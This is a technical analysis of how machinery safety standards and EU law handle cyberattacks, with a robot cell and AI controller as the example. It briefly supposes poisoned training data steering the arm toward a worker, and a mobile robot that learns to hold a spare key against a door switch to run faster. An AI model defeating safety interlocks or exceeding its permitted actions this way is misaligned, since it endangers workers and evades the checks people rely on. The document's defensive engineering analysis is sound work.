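In IEC 62443, a user may be a person, a device or a software process, so the AI controller is a user of the motion controller. Suppose someone corrupted the AI controller's training data before delivery, so that it now plans a path that swings the arm towards the open side. The security checks can all succeed while the arm moves towards a worker. The motion controller confirms that the path comes from the real AI controller, which has permission to send paths. Nobody has altered the message on the way, the conduit is meant to carry this traffic, and the log records an ordinary movement.

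Most of the foundational requirements control who can gain access to a component, change it or read its data. The 2026 draft for part 4-2 keeps this approach and describes system integrity as protection against "unauthorized manipulation or modification". The underlying assumption is that commands are acceptable if they come from an authorised source and nobody has tampered with them. This is often reasonable for a conventional program, because engineers have reviewed and tested the instructions, and the integrity check confirms that they are still the ones running. Learned software is harder to review, so its integrity is weaker evidence that its commands are safe.

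IEC 62443 could be read as covering more than access control. The 2020 definition of a security level includes confidence that the system works as intended, and a robot arm that swings at a worker is not working as intended. But that definition describes a goal, so this reading depends on whether the detailed requirements can achieve it.

Integrity checks are the best defence if an intruder alters the AI controller after installation. Part 3-3 requires control systems to detect and report unauthorised changes to software, and part 4-2 sets requirements for the integrity of a component's start-up process. However, these checks compare the software with an approved version, so they cannot detect harmful behaviour that was already in that version, or an attacker who misleads the controller through its camera images without changing its software.

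Least privilege, the principle of giving each user only the rights it needs, limits what a compromised controller can do. In the robot cell, it would prevent the AI controller from changing safety settings or updating the motion controller's software. The AI controller could still move the arm, because it needs that right to do its job. The draft for part 4-2 deletes the separate general clause on least privilege but keeps the term's definition and revises the requirement on authorisation, so the principle seems likely to survive.

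Part 3-3 also requires a control system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The owner can choose to remove power, hold the last good value or apply a fixed value. Removing power would usually suit the robot arm, whereas holding the last commanded speed could keep it moving. But nothing triggers this response if the AI controller appears to be working normally. Continuous monitoring might detect an unusual pattern of movements, though probably not before the first dangerous one. Requiring two people to approve each movement would be safer but would defeat the purpose of an automatic robot.

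Input validation, a component requirement in Part 4-2, comes closest to checking the command itself. A motion controller could use it to reject a path that leaves the permitted area or a speed of 2,500 millimetres per second where the limit is 250. This would stop many harmful commands, whatever caused them, but not a movement at a permitted speed to a permitted position where a worker is standing. To reject that command, the controller would need data on where people are, and if the worker's safety depended on that check, the controller would be performing a safety function and would have to meet ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 as well.

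## IEC TS 63074 and other guidance that joins safety with security

IEC TS 63074:2023 is a 30-page document that helps machine builders identify which requirements in the IEC 62443 series affect safety. Many of the requirements have no effect on, for example, whether a robot arm stops in time. The document selects the parts of the series that are relevant to a machine's safety controller and covers how an attack could leave the machine unable to operate safely.

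### Status and scope

IEC published TS 63074 in February 2023 as a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full standard. It replaced a 2019 technical report, a type of document that can only provide information. CENELEC adopted the text unchanged in January 2024, but its members may keep conflicting national standards, and a manufacturer who follows the specification gains no presumption of conformity.

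The only normative reference in IEC TS 63074 is IEC 62061:2021, the machinery standard on safety controllers. IEC TS 63074 also draws on the IEC 62443 series, but a machine builder can follow the specification without conforming to that series because it is not a normative reference.

IEC TS 63074 focuses on "intentional malicious actions", which ISO 12100:2010 leaves out. An attack may reach the safety controller directly or through another part of the machine, so in the robot cell the AI controller matters mainly as a possible route to the safety controller. IEC TS 63074 also mentions that attacks can affect a machine's ordinary controls, but it names only effects on productivity, performance and quality, and refers the reader to IEC 62443 for those. Neither description fits well if an intruder uses the AI controller to swing the arm at a worker and leaves the safety controller alone.

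IEC TS 63074 does not cover physical tampering by rewiring, exchanging components, or bypassing a safeguard by hand. It also excludes IT products and the design of the devices that make up a safety controller. IEC gives IEC TS 63208 as an example of a separate document on device design. The manufacturer of the cell's laser scanner has to look there, or in a similar document, for advice on securing the scanner's software.

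### From threat to security risk

The analysis links four terms, which the table applies to a speed limit that someone has altered:

| Term | What the designer has to find out | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who or what could do damage | A dismissed contractor who knows the safety controller |
| Vulnerability | Which weakness the threat could exploit | A maintenance password that nobody has changed |
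| Consequence | What happens to the safety function | The arm may move at 2,500 millimetres per second near people, not 250 |
| Security risk | How likely this combination is, and how bad | A worker could die; the likelihood is a judgement |

An attack can be dangerous without disabling a safety function. IEC's definition of a dangerous failure includes anything that makes a safety function less likely to work correctly when needed. If an intruder disables one of the cell's two power switches, the arm still stops on command, but the failure is dangerous under this definition because the safety function has lost its backup.

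IEC TS 63074 requires a vulnerability assessment that describes the devices covered, their exploitable weaknesses, and the parts of the safety controller that need protection. The machine's manufacturer usually can't do the whole security risk assessment because it doesn't know the factory where the machine will be used. It may instead assume certain threats for the kind of site it expects and choose countermeasures for them. Someone must then verify, normally at the factory, that the countermeasures are appropriate.

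That arrangement works only if the factory learns what the manufacturer assumed. An annex to IEC TS 63074 gives examples of how information can pass between the device supplier, the machine's manufacturer, the integrator and the user during design and operation. In the robot cell, the scanner's supplier might tell the cell's builder about a configuration port, and the builder might tell the factory that technicians need the port only during installation. The factory would have to report back if it later wanted to connect the cell to a remote maintenance service.

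The countermeasures follow the seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443. The 2023 edition adds a clause on protection against corruption, with advice on network architecture, wireless links, portable devices, remote access, and multi-factor authentication.

Under IEC TS 63074, as under IEC 62443, no countermeasure may adversely affect a safety function. IEC lists response time as something to investigate. If checking a message authentication code delays the scanner's signal by 20 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2,500 millimetres per second travels another 50 millimetres in that time, so the scanner has to detect people a little further away.

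### When to assess again

IEC recommends repeating the security risk assessment periodically or whenever certain events occur. A safety controller can become more vulnerable even if it stays the same, because its surroundings or the available technology change, a system fails, replacement devices are no longer available, or staff leave.

The contractor's dismissal is an obvious trigger. A factory that relied only on a review every January could leave the password valid for most of a year, so periodic reviews are a poor substitute for reacting to events. They are still useful for changes too slow to be noticed as events, such as a supplier losing interest in an old product.

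### The sequence in ISO/TR 22100-4

ISO/TR 22100-4, the 2018 report that treats attacks as crimes outside the scope of ISO 12100, still recommends that manufacturers consider security after they complete the safety risk assessment. The designer should then check the resulting protective measures for vulnerabilities and address these in an order modelled on ISO 12100, first removing the weakness by design, then limiting it with protective measures, and finally telling the user about the remaining risk.

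ISO suggests that designers ask whether the machine needs a connection to an outside system, and whether it needs one all the time. If it does need a connection, they should ask whether anyone monitors it, whether it can be limited to authorised people, and whether it can be read-only. ISO considers a machine invulnerable to these attacks if it has no direct or indirect interface to outside systems. This is true only if "indirect" includes a technician's laptop, which may recently have been on the internet.

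The report sets out five steps for the rest of the machine's life: identify threats and vulnerabilities, protect the machine, detect attacks, respond to them, and recover. ISO warns that no company involved can hand its responsibility to another, and that none has all the information needed.

The suggested division of labour is fairly practical. The manufacturer and integrator provide controls at the machine that take priority over remote commands, and some protection that does not depend on software and that nobody can bypass remotely. The user manages accounts, installs updates and disables unused ports. ISO also suggests opening remote access only at agreed times, as "an arranged rendezvous between two people". The manual should explain which connections the machine needs, at which stages of its life, and for how long.

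### Working through the altered speed limit

The designer of the robot cell could combine the two documents as follows:

1. The designer carries out the ordinary safety assessment. The arm could strike a worker at the open side, so the safety controller will hold it to 250 millimetres per second while anyone is near. If the arm needs half a second to stop, it travels at most 125 millimetres after the stop command.
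2. The designer lists everything this measure depends on: the scanner's signal, the speed sensor, the power switches and the stored limit. Technicians can rewrite the limit through the maintenance connection.
3. The designer asks why that connection exists. Technicians may need it twice a year, while the supplier's remote service keeps it open permanently. Opening it only on request would remove most of the exposure.
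4. The vulnerability assessment records the safety controller, the laptop and the remote connection as the devices concerned, the old password as a weakness, and the limit as data to protect. If the contractor raises the limit to 2,500 millimetres per second, the arm could travel up to 1.25 metres before stopping.
5. The designer chooses a response. Fixing the limit in hardware would avoid the risk. If the factory has to adjust the limit, personal accounts and a key switch on the cabinet would reduce it.
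6. The designer checks that none of these countermeasures slows or blocks the safety function.
7. The factory verifies the measures on site. When a contractor leaves, someone deletes the account and checks the stored limit.

For step 5, IEC also mentions a safety function as a possible response to a threat, such as "safety-related monitoring of limit values". In the robot cell, a separate monitor could cut the power whenever the arm exceeded 250 millimetres per second near a person. It would protect the worker from the contractor only if the contractor's login did not also give access to the monitor. The monitor is a new safety function and needs its own SIL or performance level, so in practice the sequence loops back to the safety assessment, where the designer sets that level.

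The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots and the cells built around them, added cybersecurity requirements limited to what affects robot safety. Robot makers who follow that edition have to address security, even though ISO 12100:2010 does not mention it.

### Hazards that only an attacker would create

If the designer looks for vulnerabilities only in the measures from the safety assessment, a hazard that seemed too unlikely to need a measure gets no security check.

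For example, the robot arm could throw a metal part over the fence if the gripper opened while the arm was moving at full speed and pointing towards the aisle. A designer might reasonably decide that this will almost never happen by accident and leave the fence as it is. But an intruder who controls the motion controller could cause it in a single movement. A security check of the scanner, the door switch and the safety controller would find nothing wrong, because none of them is meant to stop a flying part.

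One reply is ISO's statement that a security breach creates no new hazards. A thorough designer will have listed the thrown part as a hazard, but then dismissed it as too unlikely.

A better reply is that the first of the five steps in ISO/TR 22100-4 is broader than a check of protective measures. ISO tells the manufacturer to ask why someone would attack the machine's control system and what vulnerabilities the machine has. A team that took these questions seriously might well think of the gripper, although the step doesn't tell the team to revisit hazards it has already dismissed.

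Beginning with safety is also reasonable because a designer who doesn't yet know which functions protect people can't tell which data an attacker would most want to change. Adding a step at the end makes more sense than reversing the order. In that step, the designer would go back through every hazard accepted as improbable and ask whether one person could cause it on purpose.

### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

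IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the European edition of IEC TR 63069:2019, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It separates the work into a safety domain under IEC 61508 and a security domain under IEC 62443. Security specialists are responsible for a "security environment", in which "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers then analyse hazards assuming that this environment deals with attacks.

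This lets safety engineers keep their usual methods. In the earlier calculation for the cell's two power switches, it means setting *a*, the probability that an attack is already in place, to zero. The OPC Foundation relies on the same idea when it calls for an "appropriate security environment" around products that use OPC UA Safety.

Ladkin objected to the report before it appeared. Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, reported that many of those following the work thought its central guidance unattainable with current techniques. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, accepted that a safety analysis may assume security if someone has tried to ensure it. But the report never suggests checking whether the security assessment is complete, and Ladkin called it "inappropriately rash" to assume that the environment is good enough without such a check. In the same thread, Thomas (2019) agreed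 that everyone would like such an environment, but pointed out that defining one doesn't help anyone build it or prove they have it.

Ladkin preferred the definition used by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. ETSI's security environment includes a list of the threats to protect against and of the people or things that could carry them out. A safety engineer can then see what the list leaves out. If the security team for the robot cell has listed outside intruders and former contractors but not corrupted training data, the safety engineer knows not to rely on the AI controller's commands. Under IEC's definition, all relevant countermeasures are in place, so the engineer would be entitled to assume that somebody had dealt with the training data.

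The explicit list also lets the team check whether the measures are sufficient for the threats on it. Ladkin mentions BAN logic, a formal method for reasoning about authentication, but admits it isn't easy to use. No such method would reveal a threat the team had failed to list.

The debate continued after publication. In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, Hunter (2019), a member of the drafting group writing in a personal capacity, thought that earlier replies had not answered the critics' questions. One of these concerned the report's first guiding principle, that countermeasures should effectively guard safety-related systems against threats. The word "should" allows a milder reading, in which the security environment is a goal for the security team and the safety analysis holds only once the team has reached it. Engineers often make conditional assumptions, such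 as the assumption in a SIL calculation that a technician will test the valve every year. A factory can check the test records, but it has no comparable way to confirm that every relevant countermeasure works.

Ladkin also disputes that the two analyses can be kept fully apart. When asked whether the drafters had assumed that countermeasures never harm safety, Ladkin (2019) replied that they had ignored the point. The separation in the published report is less strict than the definition suggests, because the report includes a clause on trade-offs and places the safety and security assessments within a higher-level joint assessment. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, still called the concept "overly-strong" and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete.

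CENELEC nevertheless confirmed the European edition in February 2026. By contrast, in January 2025 IEC withdrew *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), which aimed at closer coordination. That document covered hazard analysis and threat assessment in a single clause on risk assessment and added rules for resolving conflicts between them. IEC had published it as a provisional specification with a maximum life of four years.

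### Safeguards defeated by hand or by a robot

All of this guidance is about attacks on software and data, and it covers deliberate physical tampering much less. The scope of the 2019 report that preceded IEC TS 63074 did not explicitly exclude such tampering. The 2023 edition refers to IEC 61496, on devices such as laser scanners, and ISO 14119, on interlocks, for measures against foreseeable misuse by physical manipulation.

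Sabotage is not foreseeable misuse as ISO reads the term, so coverage of the cell's door switch depends on the motive as well as the method:

| Who defeats the switch, and how | ISO 12100:2010, as ISO reads it | IEC TS 63074:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A worker in a hurry, with a wire | Covered as foreseeable misuse | Excluded |
| A dismissed employee who wants to hurt someone, with a wire | Excluded as a criminal act | Excluded |
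| The same employee, by changing the safety controller's program over the network | Excluded as a criminal act | Covered |
| A mobile robot under an intruder's control, by holding a spare key against the switch | Excluded as an attack from outside | Probably excluded as a physical bypass |
| The same robot with nobody attacking it | Unclear | Excluded |

Neither document covers an employee who bypasses a door switch with a wire. The hazard analysis in IEC 61508:2010 does, but few machine builders use that standard directly. IEC 62443 includes physical security, such as locks that keep people away from equipment, but IEC notes that this is different from preventing misuse by physical manipulation. A locked cabinet protects the safety controller, but the door switch has to be on the door, where anyone who works in the cell can reach it.

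IEC TS 63074 has a subclause on attacks through a direct physical connection, so its scope includes some attacks that require physical access, such as plugging a laptop into the safety controller. IEC also lists "intentional attacks on the hardware" among the threats that an assessment might identify, which is hard to reconcile with excluding rewiring and swapped components. IEC probably meant to include attacks that use the hardware to reach software or data, and to exclude changes to the circuit itself.

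The mobile robot is harder to classify because the attack starts in software and ends as a physical bypass. The intruder never touches the cell's safety controller, and the mobile robot's own safety functions may all work correctly while it holds the key in place. The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 would help, since a hijacked robot is plausibly a "cyber threat" that the designer must consider. The draft's wording on cyber threats does not apply if nobody attacked the robot and its software learned to hold the key because the cell runs faster that way. The best remaining description is then a malfunction, as with an AI controller that speeds up the arm unprompted, but this malfunction is in a different machine, which the cell's designer may not know about.

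Some defences work against all of these cases. For example, a switch that responds only to its own coded key is hard to fool if the key is permanently fixed to the door. The other usual defence, removing the temptation to defeat the switch, does not stop a person who wants to cause an injury. It might work on a robot whose training rewarded output, because it would have much the same reason to defeat the switch as the worker in a hurry.

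## Protection against corruption in European machinery law

IEC TS 63074 and the related technical reports are voluntary, so a manufacturer can ignore them all and still sell a robot cell in Europe today. From 20 January 2027, new machines will have to meet an essential health and safety requirement for protection against deliberate interference.

In 2018, ISO argued for leaving sabotage out of machine safety because, in its view, the law covered only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union's Machinery Regulation still defines such misuse by "readily predictable human behaviour", so ISO could continue to say that an attack is not misuse. But the regulation now covers attacks in separate requirements, so it no longer follows that they lie outside safety law.

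### Points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1

The requirements are in Annex III. Point 1.1.9 is called "Protection against corruption". The regulation does not define corruption, but the point covers accidental and intentional corruption of hardware, software and data:

| Requirement in point 1.1.9 | In the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation | A technician's laptop, or the supplier's remote service |
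| Adequate protection for hardware that carries signals or data giving access to critical software | The safety controller's maintenance port |
| Identification and adequate protection of critical software and data | The safety controller's program and the stored speed limit |
| Information, available at all times, on the installed software that the machine needs to operate safely | The version of the safety controller's program |
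| Evidence of any intervention in the software, or change to it or its configuration | A record that someone raised the speed limit |

"Critical" means critical for the machine's compliance with the essential requirements. The stored speed limit clearly qualifies, because the cell is unsafe if the value is wrong, but a program that counts finished parts doesn't.

Point 1.1.9 requires the machine to collect evidence of "legitimate or illegitimate" interventions, so the machine does not have to distinguish between them. This is useful against the dismissed contractor, whose login with a valid password looks legitimate. But the record will not protect a worker who steps through the open side that evening, and point 1.1.9 does not require an alarm or require anyone to read the log.

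Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. These influences include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording also covers attacks that alter nothing, such as flooding the cell's network with messages. The requirement applies to control systems in general, so the designer has to consider the motion controller as well as the safety controller.

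The same point rules out changes to settings, by operators or by the machine itself, that could lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, kept for five years after each upload. The log is only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request for it. The evidence under point 1.1.9 has no such restriction, so a factory could use it to investigate an incident.

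The regulation also helps with the case of the dismissed employee who bridges the door switch with a wire, which both ISO 12100:2010 and IEC TS 63074 leave out. Point 1.2.1 isn't limited to attacks through software, and the switch is part of the control system. An older rule, in point 1.4.1, requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass, whatever the motive.

Under the general principles of Annex III, a manufacturer must come as close as possible to any objective that the state of the art does not allow it to meet. The requirements therefore do not guarantee protection against corruption.

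### The application date

The regulation is still due to apply from 20 January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union amended it, but only to deal with AI. The amendment requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It does not change point 1.1.9 or point 1.2.1. A later paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same starting date for the regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland.

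Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that day may stay on sale. The rules that apply depend on when the individual machine reaches the market, so a cell designed in 2020 and first sold in February 2027 has to meet the new requirements, while an identical cell sold two months earlier does not. Industrial equipment often runs for 10 to 15 years, so many factories will have machines built to both sets of rules until about 2040.

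### The draft standard EN 50742

The regulation requires "adequate" protection but does not specify how much is adequate. At the Commission's request, CENELEC has been writing a standard, EN 50742, to specify this. The December 2025 draft covers software and data, as well as hardware that can transmit signals or data, wherever these could affect the safety of a machine. It includes the machine's interfaces to outside systems but not the systems themselves, so it covers the robot cell's remote connection but not the supplier's servers.

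The draft offers Approach A for machinery developed without reference to IEC 62443 and Approach B for machinery developed with parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 of that series. A small machine builder with no security department would probably take Approach A, and a large controller maker that already holds IEC 62443 certificates would take Approach B. The certificates alone wouldn't be enough, because Approach B has further clauses on identification and persistency.

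CENELEC ties Approach B to the 2018 and 2019 editions of those three parts. When a standard cites a dated edition, only that edition applies, so the amendments to parts 4-1 and 4-2 that CENELEC plans for 2027 would not automatically become part of EN 50742.

Approach A uses a scale of its own, the safety-related security level (SRSL). From the risk assessment to the finished protection, the work runs roughly as follows:

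1. The manufacturer assesses the machine under ISO 12100 and identifies its hazards.
2. It identifies the critical assets, meaning the hardware, software and data that safety depends on.
3. It works out how someone could corrupt them. The draft has three annexes to help with this, including 37 pages on threat modelling for safety systems, but none of them is mandatory.
4. It determines the SRSL.
5. It applies the protection that the level requires.

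Pilz's *prEN 50742*, a training course outline from a maker of safety controls, lists the inputs to the fourth step as exposure level, window of opportunity, attacker capability and attack potential. A matrix turns these into an SRSL, which Pilz gives as a level from 0 to 4. The protection requirements cover authorisation, authentication, authenticity, software integrity and physical tampering.

Pilz's list of factors includes neither the severity of the injury nor the frequency of attacks. The list comes from a course outline and may be incomplete, but the absence of frequency fits CENELEC's statement that nobody can predict the probability that someone will maliciously exploit a vulnerability. This view is close to Ladkin's position and far from the FAIR model that Cusimano and Gale recommend.

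CENELEC's members had until 27 February 2026 to comment on the draft. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, lists the revised text, FprEN 50742:2026, as in final voting in autumn 2026. By early December, the standard seems to have been neither adopted nor cited in the Official Journal. Until it is cited there, a manufacturer who follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The new requirements may well start to apply before that happens, and manufacturers would then have to show in their own way that their protection is adequate.

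### An SRSL for the stored speed limit

In the robot cell, the asset is the speed limit of 250 millimetres per second stored in the safety controller, and the threat is a dismissed contractor who still knows the maintenance password. The supplier's remote service keeps a connection to the controller always open.

Every score in this example is an assumption, as are the matrix and the rule for combining the scores, so the final standard could give a different result. Suppose the window of opportunity scores 1 for brief sessions by arrangement, 2 for working hours and 3 for permanent access. Attacker capability scores 1 for general skills, 2 for knowledge of the product and 3 for a specialist team. The two scores add up to the attack potential, which is low at 2, medium at 3 or 4, and high at 5 or 6. This matrix then gives the SRSL, leaving out level 4 for simplicity:

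| Exposure (assumed) | Low attack potential | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No port or connection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port in a locked cabinet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factory network | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reachable from outside the factory | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The contractor has permanent access (3) and knows the product (2), so the attack potential is 5, which is high. Because the controller is reachable from outside, the speed limit needs SRSL 3.

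If the factory opens the remote connection only by arrangement, the window score falls to 1, the attack potential becomes medium, and the required level drops to 2. If the designer removes the remote connection and technicians have to plug in at a locked cabinet, the required level drops to 1. With a method of this kind, the designer can lower the required level by removing access, which is usually cheaper and more dependable than defending it.

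The lower levels are valid only while the factory keeps to the arrangement. If somebody leaves the connection open after a service call, the cell is back in the first situation with protection designed for the second. CENELEC states that the draft does not address the role of the user, so it does not oblige the factory to close the connection or delete the contractor's account. The manufacturer can make both steps easy and can design the connection to close automatically after an hour.

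### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the period after sale more fully than the Machinery Regulation. The European Union adopted it in October 2024 for products with digital elements, which include most networked machines and controllers. Manufacturers must sell these products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, handle vulnerabilities that emerge later, and provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, almost eleven months after the Machinery Regulation applies. The first European standard to support the Act was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience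 Act*. The Act covers cybersecurity in general, including data theft, so it complements the Machinery Regulation's narrower focus on hazardous situations.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" attempts

Point 1.2.1 covers only malicious attempts that are reasonably foreseeable, and the regulation, like IEC 61508, contains no test for what is reasonably foreseeable. The qualifier still makes sense, because a machine builder with forty employees cannot defend its products against a hostile state, and a law that demanded this would either go unenforced or drive small firms out of the market. It is also less restrictive than it first appears, because only the attempt has to be foreseeable, not the weakness. Even if nobody knew about a particular flaw in the safety controller's login, it was foreseeable that someone would try to get past the login. Point 1.1.9 doesn't contain the qualifier. It requires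 adequate protection, so manufacturers can still argue about cost and effort, but they have less excuse for not having thought of attackers.

An attack can also become foreseeable after the sale, for instance when a researcher publishes a working exploit. Article 45 lets national authorities require action on a machine that presents a risk even though it meets all the essential requirements. An authority could use this power to make the manufacturer repair or recall the cell, but it would first have to learn of the problem.

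Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm*, an article on the website of Germany's statutory accident insurers, report that the Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation by January 2027. One of its five working groups is dealing with protection against corruption. The guide should explain the regulation's terms, including "protection against corruption", which badly needs explanation.

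### Attacks by people who are not third parties

The regulation doesn't define "third parties" either. In ordinary legal usage, they are people outside a given relationship, presumably the one between the manufacturer and the factory in this case. A remote intruder is clearly a third party. The contractor probably became one when he or she was dismissed, if not before. A technician who still works at the factory and wants to injure a colleague is harder to classify, because the regulation counts people who adjust and maintain a machine as its operators.

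The answer makes little difference for most insider attacks. If the technician raises the stored speed limit, point 1.1.9 applies because it covers intentional corruption by anyone. The rule in point 1.2.1 against dangerous changes by operators also applies. Malicious attempts by third parties are also only one example of the external influences that a control system must withstand, so other influences can count too.

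The gap is widest when an insider misuses the machine without altering it. If the technician uses an ordinary, authorised command to swing the arm towards the open side while the colleague is there, there is no corruption in the usual sense and arguably no third party. That leaves the general duty to design control systems so that hazardous situations do not arise. Whether an AI system acting without anyone's instructions could count as a third party is a separate question.

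One defence of the phrase is that a manufacturer can't protect a machine from its owner. An owner who is determined to hurt people can replace the safety controller, remove the fence or buy a different machine. Criminal law and the employer's duties to its workers are better suited to that case. This defence is persuasive for owners but much less so for technicians, who have limited rights that the manufacturer can design for.

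The standard may turn out broader than the law on this point. Serbia's standards institute describes the draft as covering "malicious third-party actions", but the draft's own scope clause refers to intentional corruption, "including malicious", and doesn't mention third parties.

### Existing safety functions and new hazards

CENELEC writes in the introduction to the draft that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards", and that the risk can only be assessed by its impact on functional safety. The manufacturer identifies hazards through an ordinary assessment under the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, which excludes attacks. It then mostly has to keep intruders from undermining the safety functions that this assessment required.

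There are good reasons to protect the existing safety functions. They already guard against the worst hazards that the designer knows of, so protecting them prevents many of the injuries an attacker could cause. A designer can also list everything that the cell's automatic stop depends on, but can never complete a list of what an intruder might do with a robot arm. A small manufacturer is therefore more likely to succeed at protecting the stop than at anticipating every attack.

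But the approach doesn't fit well with CENELEC's other premise, that the probability of a malicious attempt is unpredictable. The cell has no safety function to stop the gripper from throwing a metal part over the fence, because the designer judged such an accident too improbable. If nobody can predict the probability of an attack, the designer can't assume that a thrown part is just as improbable when an intruder controls the motion controller, and so can no longer accept this known hazard for that reason.

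The law is stricter here because point 1.2.1 refers to attempts that lead to a hazardous situation, whether or not they disable a safety function. It also requires designers to pay particular attention to keeping the machine from dropping or ejecting a piece that it holds, which applies to the gripper. The draft can be read the same way, since CENELEC also mentions attackers who operate a machine "outside safe parameters". But a manufacturer who protects only the existing safety functions could overlook an attack that makes the gripper throw a part.

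According to a standards catalogue, the draft addresses point 1.1.9 and items (a) and (f) of point 1.2.1, of which item (a) covers malicious attempts. If the Official Journal cites the standard for item (a) without restriction, a manufacturer could follow the standard, overlook the gripper and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority could challenge the presumption, most likely after someone had been hurt. A final review of the hazards accepted as improbable would avoid this. For the gripper, the review might lead to a mechanical lock that holds the part until the arm stops, whatever the motion controller commands.

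## Whether independent safety functions contain a hostile controller

A mechanical lock on the gripper works whatever the motion controller commands, and much the same is true of most of what functional safety engineers build, because they never relied on the AI controller to protect anyone. If the scanner, safety controller and power switches stop the arm whenever a worker comes near, it makes no difference to the worker whether the last command came from a programming error, a badly trained planner or an intruder.

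The independence argument is the best reply to the claim that safety standards leave people unprotected against a hostile controller, meaning one whose commands work towards harm, with or without an attacker behind them. The argument is strong for a fenced robot arm with separate protection, but weaker for machines that carry dangerous objects, drive around or have to keep their balance.

### Control and protection in IEC 61508

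IEC 61508 distinguishes a machine's ordinary control system from the systems that protect people. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, explains that the assessment centres on the machine and its control system because together they create the risk that exists before anyone adds protection.

A designer could make the risk look small by claiming that the ordinary controller hardly ever errs. IEC (1997) restricts such claims in clause 7.5.2.4 of a late draft of the first edition. A designer who does not want to treat the ordinary controller as a safety-related system has to meet four requirements:

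1. Data must support the claimed rate of dangerous failures. The data can come from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
2. The claimed rate may not be lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
3. The designer must determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the controller and take them into account when specifying the protection.
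4. The controller must be separate and independent from the protective systems.

IEC's own summary from 2005, reprinted on an Omron help page, gives the same requirements, figure and clause number. The numbering may differ in the 2010 edition, which uses 7.5.2.2 for its recommendation on security requirements. The reason for the figure still applies, because 10⁻⁵ per hour remains the upper end of the SIL 1 band. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming SIL 1 and would have to do the work SIL 1 requires.

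Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 sets the same limit for the process industry. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, calls it probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. Plant engineers who believe their control loops perform better than the limit can't take credit for that performance without turning the loops into safety equipment.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The designer of the robot cell must assume that the AI controller will do something dangerous at least that often, however well it performs in tests. A designer who can't meet the four requirements has to develop the controller as a safety-related system, which few developers of learned software would want to do.

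IEC thus sets a minimum level of distrust, and a designer may assume a much worse controller. But a note to the clause makes the arrangement depend on the "normal demand rate" from the ordinary controller, and the three permitted kinds of data all concern accidental failures. A hostile controller might trigger the safety functions every minute, so the designer needs to know how much protection would remain.

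### Constant demands

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the basic relation for a safety function that is rarely needed:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the probability of failure is 10⁻³, a technician tests the function once a year, and the ordinary controller makes a demand once every ten years. Dangerous events then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ a year, or one every 10,000 years.

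If a hostile controller makes a demand every minute, the same multiplication gives 526 dangerous events a year. That would be the end of the independence argument, but the multiplication is wrong at such a high rate. The 10⁻³ is not a fresh chance of failure each time the function acts, like the roll of a die. It is the average share of time that the function spends broken. With yearly tests, a fault lasts half a year on average, so the rate of breakdowns, λ, follows from

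λ × ½ year = 10⁻³, which gives λ = 2 × 10⁻³ per year.

The function therefore breaks down about once in 500 years. However many demands the controller makes, a dangerous event can happen only after the function breaks down. Constant demands will then cause one almost immediately. The frequency of dangerous events approaches but cannot exceed the frequency of breakdowns, provided that someone stops and repairs the machine after the first event.

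For demands that arrive at random at a rate *d*, with a time *T* between tests, the expected number of dangerous events per year is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) ÷ (dT)].

The part in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives after the breakdown but before the next test. With yearly tests, the results are as follows:

| Demands on the function | Simple multiplication | Limited by the breakdown rate |
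|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year |
| One a year | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One a month | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| One a minute | 526 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

The hostile controller has made over five million times as many demands, but the danger has risen only by a factor of twenty. Random faults still occur at the same rate, because an attack doesn't make the relays and circuits break sooner. The function also remains SIL 2. A failure probability of 10⁻³ is at the edge of the SIL 2 band for rare demands, and a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, is within the band for frequent ones.

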